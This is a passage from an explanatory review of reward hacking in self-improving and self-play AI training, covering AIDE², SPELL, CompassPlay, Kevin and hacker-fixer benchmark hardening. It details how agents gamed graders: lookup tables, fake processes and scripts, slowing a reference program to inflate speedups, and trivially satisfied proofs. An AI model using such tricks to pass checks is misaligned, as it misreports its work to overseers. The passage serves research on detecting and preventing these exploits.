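Node 114 does not seem to have become a parent. The selection rule excludes any agent with a perfect score, apparently because the system looks for possible improvements by examining failed tasks, and such an agent has no failures to examine. Zhang and colleagues kept the rest of their settings for this experiment and describe no descendants of node 114.

The exclusion was lucky, since it would not have applied to an exploit that scored 1.9. If the system divided scores by 2 before applying the selection formula, an agent with a score of 1.9 and no children would have a weight of 0.989, compared with 0.966 for one with a score of 1.67. The formula levels off near the top, so the exploit would have been only about 2 percent more likely than the legitimate fix to produce the next agent. A system that always edits the top-scoring agent would have chosen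 the exploit.

Picking an agent to use at the end of a search is another round of selection, and anyone picking by score alone would have chosen node 114. Sakana AI says the exploit was easy to catch because there was a record of every agent's ancestry and code changes. The company also says markers were removed in "some cases", so node 114 may not have been the only agent to remove them.

### A grade that the working agent cannot see

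*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI. AIDE² improves agents that do research tasks, such as training a machine learning model or designing an algorithm for a scheduling puzzle. An agent receives some working code and a fixed budget in dollars. It edits the code repeatedly and sees a public score after each attempt. When the money runs out, it chooses one solution to return.

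A separate program tests that solution on private data. If x₁ to x_T are the solutions that agent a returns for T tasks, and r₁ to r_T are the private scoring functions, the agent's grade is

g(a) = [r₁(x₁) + r₂(x₂) + … + r_T(x_T)] / T.

In AIDE², a rewrite replaces the current best agent only if its grade is higher. The Capture the Flag agents similarly learned from one signal, their internal rewards, and were selected by another, their wins. AIDE²'s two scores measure the same kind of success on different data, so the grade is meant to catch solutions that work only on the data the agent has seen.

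In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues had an agent build a C compiler while a tree search called AIDE, an ancestor of the AIDE² agents, kept the version with the best visible score. At one point the search had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, but it later selected a program that looked up memorised answers.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% |
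| Lookup table | 97% | 0% |

AIDE² might not have prevented this choice, because its agents also use the public score to guide their work on each task. But an agent that returned the lookup table would get a grade of 0, while one that returned the genuine compiler would get 43 percent. Over many tasks, selection should favour agents that tend to write genuine solutions.

In the main run, a fixed agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years did the rewriting, using a stronger language model, so the agent under revision did not rewrite itself, despite the term "recursive self-improvement". The researchers later had one of the improved agents do the rewriting in three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-built agent did it, so there was no sign that the improved agent was better at rewriting.

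### Seven accepted rewrites in 100 steps

The main run lasted eight days and covered the original agent and 99 proposed rewrites. Seven rewrites beat the best grade so far, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-built agent's 0.749.

In AIDE², each accepted rewrite became the parent of every proposal until the next one was accepted. The system had no archive of older agents to return to, so an exploit that raised the grade could have reached all later agents. AIDE² therefore depends more on the quality of its selection score than the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

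Across the main run and two others, about a quarter of the rewrites rejected after private grading had a better public score than the current best agent. A system that selected on the public score would have accepted them. They were not necessarily exploits, since some may just have been lucky on the public data.

The working agent never sees the grade, but the agent that proposes rewrites does and uses it to plan its next proposal. Over 99 proposals, the search could have adapted to quirks of the private data or kept rewrites that scored well by luck. The accepted rewrites raised the grade by only 0.011 on average, and Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs.

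Results on unrelated benchmarks suggest that most of the improvement was real. The average score on a set of programming-contest problems rose from 1,536 for the starting agent to 1,790 for the final one. On a weather-forecasting task unlike anything used for selection, the gain in forecast skill rose from 0.26 to 0.79. The final agent matched or beat the human-built agent on all four unrelated benchmarks.

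### Fewer kernels that were fast only in the test

The researchers measured reward hacking on a type of task that had not been used for selection. The agents wrote GPU kernels and saw how fast each one ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train small neural networks and checked whether the speedup remained. There were 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, and the agents had 20 steps for each attempt.

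A combination counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2 percent faster by itself but either kept less than half of its speedup in training or crashed there. Speedups and survival were averages over three attempts. The percentages correspond to these counts:

| Agent | Combinations with reward hacking | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 21 of 38 | 55% |
| Agent from step 47 | 15 of 38 | 39% |
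| Agent from step 85 | 12 of 38 | 32% |
| Human-built agent | 15 of 38 | 39% |

If the combinations were independent, a drop from 21 to 12 would occur by chance about one time in 20. A difference of three, as between the final agent and the human-built one, would occur by chance nearly half the time, so it is not evidence that the final agent is better in this respect. These estimates are rough because all the agents faced the same combinations, some of which may share a kernel.

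Weco's first announcement apparently gave different figures. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a consultancy's summary of that announcement in July, reports that the rate fell from 63 to 34 percent and that the human-built agent's rate was 42 percent. The direction is the same as in the later paper, but the starting agent's rate differs by 8 points, which is more than the paper's gap between the final agent and the human-built one.

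Under this definition, a kernel that is slower in training for an innocent reason, such as different input sizes, still counts as reward hacking. A kernel that is no faster by itself does not count, so the rate could have declined because the agent found fewer speedups of any kind. The final agent did well on other optimisation tasks, which makes this explanation less likely, but the rates alone cannot rule it out.

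The largest limitation is that these figures come from one lineage. The two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, and Srikanth and colleagues published no hacking rates for them. The agent at step 85 descends from the one at step 47, so a single early rewrite that happened to discourage exploits would have lowered the rate for both.

### What changed in the agent's code

Srikanth and colleagues did not identify which rewrites reduced reward hacking. The most obvious candidate is one that makes the final agent add a sentence to every request for code, reminding the language model that private data will determine the score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. That reminder would apply to kernels as well as to the tasks used for selection.

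Earlier work gives reason to doubt that a reminder is enough. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested a stronger version, in which the model periodically reviewed its own attempts for signs of exploitation. On kernel tasks, reviews after an average of 15 percent of steps reduced the hacking rate from 78.5 to 61.5 percent, but reviews after 10 or 20 percent of steps did not reduce it. On algorithm puzzles, a review after every improvement in the visible score was associated with an increase in the hacking rate from 44.1 to 64.8 percent.

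Another candidate is the way the agent searches. The starting agent always tried to improve its highest-scoring solution, and in one published example nearly all of its attempts descended from a single draft. An exploit in that draft would have spread to almost everything that followed, as happened in the worst seeds of the transaction-scheduling search. The final agent switches between five approaches, including a conservative one and an aggressive rewrite, and keeps solutions of each kind to build on. This gives solutions without exploits more time to improve. However, the agent still returns the solution with the highest public score, even if that solution uses an exploit.

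The final agent has a safeguard meant to avoid lucky results, which penalises solutions whose scores are far from the median of the best ones. When the researchers replayed this rule on the outside benchmarks, they found it had never changed which solution the agent returned.

In one of the selection tasks, a single failed test case made the private scoring script crash on all the others. The final agent's code also included a small patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues find it interesting that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it.

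The repair is weak evidence of honesty. The bug took away points for test cases that a solution had passed, so there was little to exploit, and fixing it would have raised the agent's own grade. The patch may account for some of the improvement in the grade during the run, but it cannot explain the results on outside benchmarks. The episode also shows that the agent's code could affect the private scoring. A patch that counted failed cases as passed would have raised the grade even more. Keeping the test data private does not protect a grade if the agent can change the program that calculates it.

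### An earlier study in which hacking increased

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, also from Weco, found the opposite trend. Zhao and colleagues reprint it in the appendix of *SpecBench*. In each run, a tree search improved a single program, always guided by the visible score. The study measured reward hacking as the gap between the share of tasks on which that score improved and the share on which performance in real training improved. This gap more than doubled as the search went from 10 steps to 100.

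The studies differ in more than whether the score was visible, so their results are not enough to conclude that selecting on a visible score increases reward hacking and selecting on a hidden one reduces it.

| | Earlier study | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| What each step edits | A kernel | The agent that writes kernels |
| Score that decides what to keep | Visible | Private |
| What the trend compares | The same search after 10 and 100 steps | Different agents with 20 steps each |
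| Language model | Three models | Gemini 3 Flash |
| What counts as hacking | Faster alone, no faster in training | Faster alone, keeps less than half the speedup in training |
| Result | 26.4% to 57.8% | 55% to 32% |

The third row matters most because the earlier study shows what happens when one agent has more time to work on a kernel, while AIDE² compares agents that all have the same short time. Both trends could hold at once. The final AIDE² agent might exploit the visible score less than its ancestor does after 20 steps, but still exploit it much more after 100 steps than after 20.

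### Does the private grade explain the difference?

There is a good argument that grading on private data contributed to the fall in the hacking rate on kernels. Solutions that exploit the public data tend to do badly on the private data, and the rejected rewrites show that the private grade often changed the decision. If selection had favoured exploitation, the hacking rate would probably not have fallen.

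But the human-built agent, which AIDE² did not produce, had the same 39 percent rate as the agent from step 47, which is a reason for caution. Better agents may exploit their scores less because they are better at finding real improvements. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps with weaker language models, which is consistent with this explanation. If it is correct, selecting on the public score might also have reduced reward hacking, as long as it produced better agents.

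A private grade also misses any problem that its tests don't check for. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs, all of them valid, but it often accepted invalid programs without an error, such as one that declares the same variable twice. Hiding some of the suite during development would not have exposed the problem, because none of its programs tested for it.

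Making more tests visible does not reliably narrow the gap between visible and held-out results. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for a database but grew by 25 points for the C compiler.

To test this directly, researchers would run AIDE² several times from the same starting agent, with the same budget and tasks. Half the runs would accept a rewrite only if it improved the average public score of the agent's solutions, and the other half only if it improved their average private grade. The agent that proposes rewrites would see only the score used in its own run. The researchers would then measure every accepted agent on the kernel tasks after 20 and 100 steps, and report how many real and false speedups it found.

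If hacking fell only in the runs with the private grade, the grade would be the likely cause. If it fell equally in runs with and without the grade, better search methods or prompts would be a more likely cause. Adding the final agent's reminder about private data to the starting agent would isolate the effect of that reminder.

Srikanth and colleagues consider further full runs prohibitively expensive, but a cheaper test would be to take the rejected rewrites that improved the public score but not the private grade, and run them on the same 38 combinations as the accepted agents. If the private grade filters out agents that exploit their scores, the rejected agents should have a higher hacking rate. This test would not show how the difference builds up over generations, because the rejected agents had no descendants.

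## Language models that train on tasks and tests they set one another

In AIDE², people wrote the tasks and the grading programs. *Proposer-solver self-play* gives much of that work to language models. A proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it several times, and a verifier marks each attempt correct or incorrect. The verifier can be an ordinary program, a language model or a vote among the solver's own answers. In many systems a single network fills all the roles under different instructions, and its weights change after every round.

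When language models set one another tasks, the aim is an endless supply of problems that get harder as the solver improves. But a flaw in the verifier can influence the tasks as well as the answers, because the proposer can learn to write tasks on which exploiting the flaw earns reward.

### Paying the proposer for difficulty

Ideally, a proposer would earn reward for tasks that teach the solver something, but that is hard to measure. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common substitute. If s is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, the proposer's reward is

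1 − s, for 0 < s < 1.

A task that every attempt solves, or that none does, earns no such reward. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SPELL*, use a bell-shaped curve instead, which peaks where the solver succeeds half the time:

exp(−(s − 0.5)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 1/6.

With eight attempts per task, the two rules pay as follows.

| Attempts accepted | 1 − s | Bell-shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
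| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.08 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the best-paid task is one that the solver almost never gets right. It may be a hard problem just within reach, or a worthless one on which a single attempt got lucky. Suppose the proposer writes a four-option question with an arbitrary answer key, so that the solver can only guess. The expected reward over eight attempts is

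0.75 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.65,

while a sound problem that the solver gets right half the time earns only 0.50.

The bell-shaped reward reverses the order, giving 0.38 to the worthless question and 0.68 to the sound one. Yang and colleagues argue that questions with wrong reference answers usually have success rates near 0 or 1, where their curve gives little reward. A yes-or-no question with an arbitrary answer is an exception. Guesses succeed half the time, so it gets the same reward as the sound question.

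A bug in the verifier, like a lucky guess, can earn credit for an attempt that didn't solve the task. If a task is impossible but one attempt in eight triggers the bug, the first rule gives a reward of 0.875, which is higher than the reward for almost any task that can be solved legitimately.

The solve rate also doesn't measure which skill a task exercises. In its coding experiments, *CompassPlay* compared a proposer trained on 1 − s with one that received no reward of its own. The rewarded proposer led to better results on coding tests (56.9 percent against 55.0) but not on mathematics tests (47.7 against 48.0). The version without a proposer reward was run only once, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that harder tasks helped with mathematics.

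### What can go wrong when one model does everything

SPELL trains one language model to answer questions about long documents. As questioner, the model reads a few documents and writes a question with a reference answer. As responder, it answers the question eight times using a larger set of documents. As verifier, it judges eight times whether each response means the same as the reference answer, and the majority decides. Training raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of long-document tests from 38.2 to 47.2.

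Without safeguards, the questioner could keep writing trivial or repetitive questions. SPELL therefore shows it the three most recent questions that the responder could sometimes solve and prompts it to write a harder one. It also makes the responder try each question without the documents. If the responder succeeds, the system discards the question and gives the questioner a reward of −0.5. Removing the memory of past questions lowered the average score by 2.9 points, and removing the no-document check lowered it by 1.0 point. Without the memory, the difficulty of new questions also became erratic.

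The responder could exploit its reward in a different way, by listing every plausible answer, because a simple matching rule gives full marks to any response that contains the reference answer. The verifier cannot lower this score, since the responder's reward is the higher of the matching score and the verifier's vote. Yang and colleagues chose this design so that correct answers worded differently from the reference would still be rewarded, and the average fell by 3.2 points without the verifier.

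The SPELL researchers also tried replacing the matching rule with a much larger outside model, which would probably reject a list of guesses. The average score stayed at 47.2, so gaming the match was probably not a serious problem for this model. This evidence is weaker than it seems because several of the tests also give a response the higher of a matching score and a language model's verdict, so a habit of listing answers could raise both the training reward and the test score. But SPELL also improved base models on short mathematics problems, where listing answers would help little, so much of the gain is probably real.

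In SPELL, the verifier is the most exposed to reinforcing its own errors because it learns from its own votes. Each judgment earns 1 if it agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise. If five of eight judgments wrongly accept a response, those five earn the reward, and training makes the verifier more likely to repeat the mistake. To counter this, SPELL trains the verifier only on cases where its majority vote agrees with the matching rule.

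| Verifier | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trains on votes that agree with the matching rule | 47.2 |
| Never trains | 46.8 |
| Trains on all its own votes | 45.7 |
| No verifier | 44.0 |

So a verifier that learned from unchecked votes did worse than one that did not learn. The differences are small and come from one model, but one would expect this order if the verifier was amplifying its own errors.

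### Partners that profit from the same flaw

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) point out that a proposer's answer to its own question deserves no more trust than the solver's, since both roles start from the same model. For arithmetic and algebra, they treat the solver's most common answer as correct instead of relying on the proposer's. This rewards the solver for agreeing with itself, so if all its attempts at a question make the same mistake, they all earn full reward.

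For programming tasks, the proposer writes five unit tests, small checks that run the program on an example and compare the result with an expected one. The solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes, and the proposer gets 1 if the program passes some but not all of them. Suppose the solver writes a correct program. If all five tests are right, the program passes them all and the proposer gets nothing. If one test is wrong, the program passes only four, so the proposer is rewarded for writing a faulty test.

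Chen and colleagues did not measure how many tests were faulty, but accuracy on a set of contest programming problems still rose from 32 to 39 percent. Accuracy also rose from 79 to 95 percent on three-digit multiplication and from 44 to 60 percent on linear equations. A control that rewarded only the correct answer format reached 55 percent on linear equations, so most of that gain may have come from learning how to present an answer.

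The hiders in hide-and-seek learned to block box surfing because it lowered their reward, but a proposer and solver can both gain from the same exploit. If the solver cannot solve a task but a bug makes the verifier accept two of its eight wrong attempts, the solver's average reward rises from 0 to 0.25 and, under the 1 − s rule, the proposer's rises from 0 to 0.75. Both would earn less if either stopped using the bug.

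The proposer's incentive changes only if the solver learns to trigger the bug every time. Then s is 1 and the proposer gets no reward for the task, so training steers the proposer towards other tasks, including ones where the bug still works only some of the time. The faulty tasks may become rarer, but the bug remains in the verifier and the solver has still learned to exploit it.

Older forms of this method, used to train robots, made the proposer and solver compete by rewarding the proposer when the solver failed. Such a proposer would avoid tasks on which an exploit works. But a language model can write anything, so as the proposer it could also earn the full reward by asking impossible questions. The condition s > 0 rules this out.

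### Programs with proofs

If neither partner will expose a bad verifier, one solution is to start with a good one. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses *formal verification*, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The specification states which inputs the program may receive and what must be true of its output. Unlike a unit test, which checks a single input, the proof covers every permitted input.

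They illustrate the difference with a program that should recognise prime numbers and a single test, which checks whether it returns true for 3. A program that returns true only for 3 passes the test but would fail a formal specification of primality, because it gives the wrong answer for 5.

A verifier is *sound* if every program it accepts meets the specification, and *complete* if it accepts every program that meets the specification. No general-purpose verifier can be both. Verus, which Wilf and colleagues use to check Rust programs, is sound but rejects some correct programs, so they train the solver only on programs Verus accepts and do not penalise it for programs Verus rejects.

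In each round, the solver writes ten programs for every specification and learns from the accepted ones. The proposer then sees 12 existing specifications, labelled by how often the solver succeeded on them, and writes new ones that should be easy, medium, hard or impossible. The proposer has no reward and its weights stay fixed. Only the examples in its instructions change, so it cannot learn to exploit a measure of difficulty, but it also has only loose control of difficulty. The solver passed 55 percent of its attempts on tasks meant to be easy and 36 percent on those meant to be hard.

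The table shows how often a model's first program was correct on three sets of problems. The model was trained on the first set but not on the other two.

| Training | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| New problems, no check of solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Checked solutions, no new problems | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |

Without verification, training on the new problems brought almost no benefit, and on HumanEval the model did worse than one not trained on them. This is strong evidence that this kind of self-play needs some way to remove wrong answers. It does not show how much formal proof adds to ordinary testing, because Wilf and colleagues did not train a version that used unit tests. They also did not count exploits.

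### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Soundness guarantees that a program meets its specification, not that the specification describes what anyone wanted. One of the examples in *Propose, Solve, Verify* is a function that finds the largest number in a list. Its specification has two requirements on the result:

1. No number in the list is larger than the result.
2. Some number in the list equals the result.

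If a proposer left out the second line, the specification would still look reasonable. But a program could then always return 2,147,483,647, the largest number a signed 32-bit integer can hold, without reading the list. Verus would correctly accept this program because it meets the specification.

Any program satisfies a specification whose input conditions contradict each other. For example, if a specification applies only to lists that are both empty and not empty, no list qualifies. More than half of the specifications the proposer wrote failed Wilf and colleagues' filter, but the filter checks only whether a specification is well formed, not whether it is useful. To run the filter, they give Verus a placeholder program and set it to accept the placeholder without checking it.

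The placeholder contains the statement "assume(false)", which makes Verus assume something false, from which it can prove anything. A solver allowed to write the same statement could pass every task, so a training system has to reject programs that contain it. Verus itself may also have bugs, so Wilf and colleagues describe its guarantee as sound only if the software it relies on is correct, although elsewhere they call the training signal "non-exploitable".

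Even a perfect specification and verifier protect only the solver's reward. *CompassPlay* documents an exploit of the proposer's reward in a system where Lean, a widely used proof checker, verified every proof. The paper replaces 1 − s with an estimate of how much a task would help. The estimate uses gradients, the directions in which training examples push a network's weights. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradient from its proposed task and the gradient from a reference task that represents the target skill. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

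In the theorem-proving experiment, the proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a related one. The proof of the original theorem supplied the reference gradient. An easy way to match the direction of that gradient is to propose the same theorem again, and the proposer learned to do so. At round 39, 77.5 percent of the eligible proposals were identical to the original apart from the names of theorems and variables. By round 75, 96 percent were near copies.

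Lean accepted the copied theorems because they were true and their proofs were valid. The fix multiplies the reward by a novelty factor, 1 − J, where J is the share of distinct words and symbols that the two statements have in common, so an exact copy earns nothing. The share of near copies stayed below 0.5 percent from round 60 to round 150. At round 40, only 1 percent of proposals were pure renamings, so the proposer had not simply learned to disguise its copies.

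| Proposer's reward | Theorems solved, compared with 1 − s |
|---|---|
| Gradient only | 3.1 more |
| Novelty only | 7.9 fewer |
| Gradient and novelty | 13.6 more |

These are averages over the first 115 rounds, from one run for each reward, and the differences are tiny relative to the more than 3,000 theorems to solve. The copying proposer did no worse than the one trained on difficulty. The combined reward had a clearer advantage in computing time, needing 40 percent less to reach the final result of the 1 − s method.

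In the coding version, the reference tasks were 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw and so could not copy. Compared with 1 − s, average scores were 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics, though the mathematics scores varied by about that much between runs.

### When the only rewarded attempt is a hack

Population-based training amplifies an exploit by copying the agent that found it. A single model can get a similar effect from the way its training algorithm compares attempts. In GRPO, which SPELL also uses, the model makes G attempts at a task, and each attempt gets an *advantage*, which sets how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely:

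advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose one attempt earns a reward R and the others earn nothing. The average is R/G and the standard deviation is R√(G − 1)/G, so the advantage of the successful attempt is

(R − R/G) / (R√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1).

Suppose k of the G attempts in a group earn the same reward R and the rest earn nothing. If an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, each successful attempt gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k). With one success in 16 attempts, the success gets 3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. R cancels out, so a trick that earns a tiny reward gets the same advantage as an excellent solution that earns a large one, provided that nothing else in the group earns anything.

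| Successful attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0 |

Part of this effect would occur even without dividing by the standard deviation, because a rare success is further above the average. A lone success would then count 1.9 times as much as each of eight successes, compared with 3.9 times as much when the division is included.

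Training reinforces each use of an exploit most strongly when the exploit is rare and honest attempts fail. If 1 percent of attempts use the exploit, a group of 16 has about a 15 percent chance of containing at least one that does. As the exploit becomes more common, training reinforces each use less strongly, but the reinforcement stays positive until every attempt in the group uses the exploit. All rewards are then equal and all advantages are zero, so the group provides no training signal to move the model back towards honest work.

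Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (*Kevin*, 2025) apparently ran into this problem when they trained models to write CUDA kernels like those that Sakana AI had tried to evolve. A kernel scored 0 if its results were wrong, and otherwise 0.3 plus its speed relative to the standard PyTorch version. A small model with seven billion parameters often used the standard version instead of writing a kernel, for example by copying its code or by falling back on it when the model's own code failed. Such a submission gives correct results at about the same speed as the standard version, so it scores around 1.3.

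Baronio and colleagues say that when the model could not write correct kernels, the hacked ones were "likely" the only attempts with a positive reward, and that the normalisation then reinforced them disproportionately. This is their interpretation rather than a count of the rewarded attempts, but it fits the arithmetic and what happened when they switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, partly to prevent the hacks.

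A made-up group of 16 attempts shows why a stronger model helps. If one attempt is a hack that scores 1.3 and the other 15 fail, the hack's advantage is 3.9. If three of those 15 are instead legitimate kernels that run at half the normal speed and score 0.8 each, the hack's advantage falls to 2.6, and each legitimate kernel gets 1.4, or 4.1 in total. The hack still gets more reinforcement than any other single attempt, but the legitimate kernels together get more than the hack.

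The stronger model still hacked some tasks. When a task required combining several operations into one kernel, it combined only the simple ones and left the computationally heavy one to PyTorch. The researchers then gave a score of 0 to any response that used PyTorch's ready-made operations. With that rule, the share of test tasks for which the model wrote a correct kernel rose from 56 to 82 percent.

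Their final method let the model revise each kernel and compared 64 attempts at a time, from 16 sequences of four. If a first draft were the only one of the 64 to earn a reward, its advantage would be √63, or about 7.9. A larger group makes it more likely that at least one honest attempt succeeds, but if none does, a lone hack gets a larger advantage.

### Setting a hacker against a fixer

Engineers can also add the rivalry that proposer-solver training lacks. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) use one language model to look for exploits and another to repair the grader. This makes a routine of the debugging that happened by accident in the evolution experiments.

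To measure the scale of the problem, the researchers first told three leading models to pass the graders for 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work. The models could not see the graders' code. At least one model succeeded on each of 323 tasks, or 16 percent. A language model sorted hacks from honest solutions, and the researchers found no errors when they checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand. The 16 percent is the share of tasks that at least one model could cheat on when told to try, not how often models cheat unprompted.

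Many tasks had several loopholes. One asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents installed empty software packages with the right names, some started a dummy process, and some replaced the program that lists resolutions with a script that printed the expected three. A repair for any one of these would have left the others open, which is why the method repeats three steps:

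1. The hacker tries to pass the grader without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, the fixer changes the grader to reject that exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the solver still passes.

The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. The models' weights do not change, so they compete because of their instructions rather than a reward. The loop also helps the hacker by letting it read the grader's code, which the agents graded later cannot do, and helps the fixers by sharing their repairs across tasks.

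Reading the code led to at least one exploit that none of 49 attackers without code access found. On the kernel tasks, the grader calculated speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by the new kernel's. A hacker found the reference program in memory and slowed it down by making it do useless work, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, and tested the repaired graders against stronger models. "With hints" means the attacker received a description of a known exploit.

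| Test with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kernel tasks, before | After | Terminal Bench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with hints that succeed | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints that succeed | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts that pass | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The researchers had to intervene in the loop to get the seemingly perfect kernel results, which also held against Claude Opus 4.7. To save computation, they had replaced the solver in step 3 with a fixed reference solution that never used the standard command for loading custom kernels, so nothing alerted the fixer when its repairs blocked that command. Before they corrected it, the final grader stopped every attack but also rejected every honest kernel. The researchers then showed the fixer the honest attempts that had failed and had it relax two of the defences, which restored the pass rate to 98 percent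 without letting any of the test attacks through.

Sharing repairs had made the problem worse, because a system that copies repairs can spread a bad one, just as population-based training can spread a bad agent. At the 11th iteration, one fixer noticed that a shared defence broke honest kernels. It narrowed the defence, and 94 percent of Gemini's honest attempts passed again. In the next two rounds, the broad version was copied back from other tasks and overwrote the correction. Sharing also did a great deal of good, since the final grader for that task contained defences from 13 other tasks and none of its own.

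On Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, a language model did act as the solver, but the repaired graders still rejected honest work more often than the originals did. In one task, debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a check that compared the agent's calculations with a reference. The check stopped agents from faking a success signal, but it also failed legitimate solutions that used a slightly different method. One successful solver shows only that a task is still possible, so the grader may still reject other good solutions.

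The repairs also worked less well against the hinted attacks, which human researchers had devised. The loop can fix only the exploits its hacker finds, and Zhong and colleagues concede that some of the human exploits required creative leaps that current agents miss. Some tasks also have flaws that no grader can fix. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

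Rejecting honest work matters more when the grader supplies a training reward than when it only ranks finished models. If a grader fails every honest attempt, as the raw kernel grader does, the model has nothing to learn from until it finds an exploit that the hacker missed. That exploit would be the only rewarded attempt in its group, and in a group of 16 its advantage would be 3.9.
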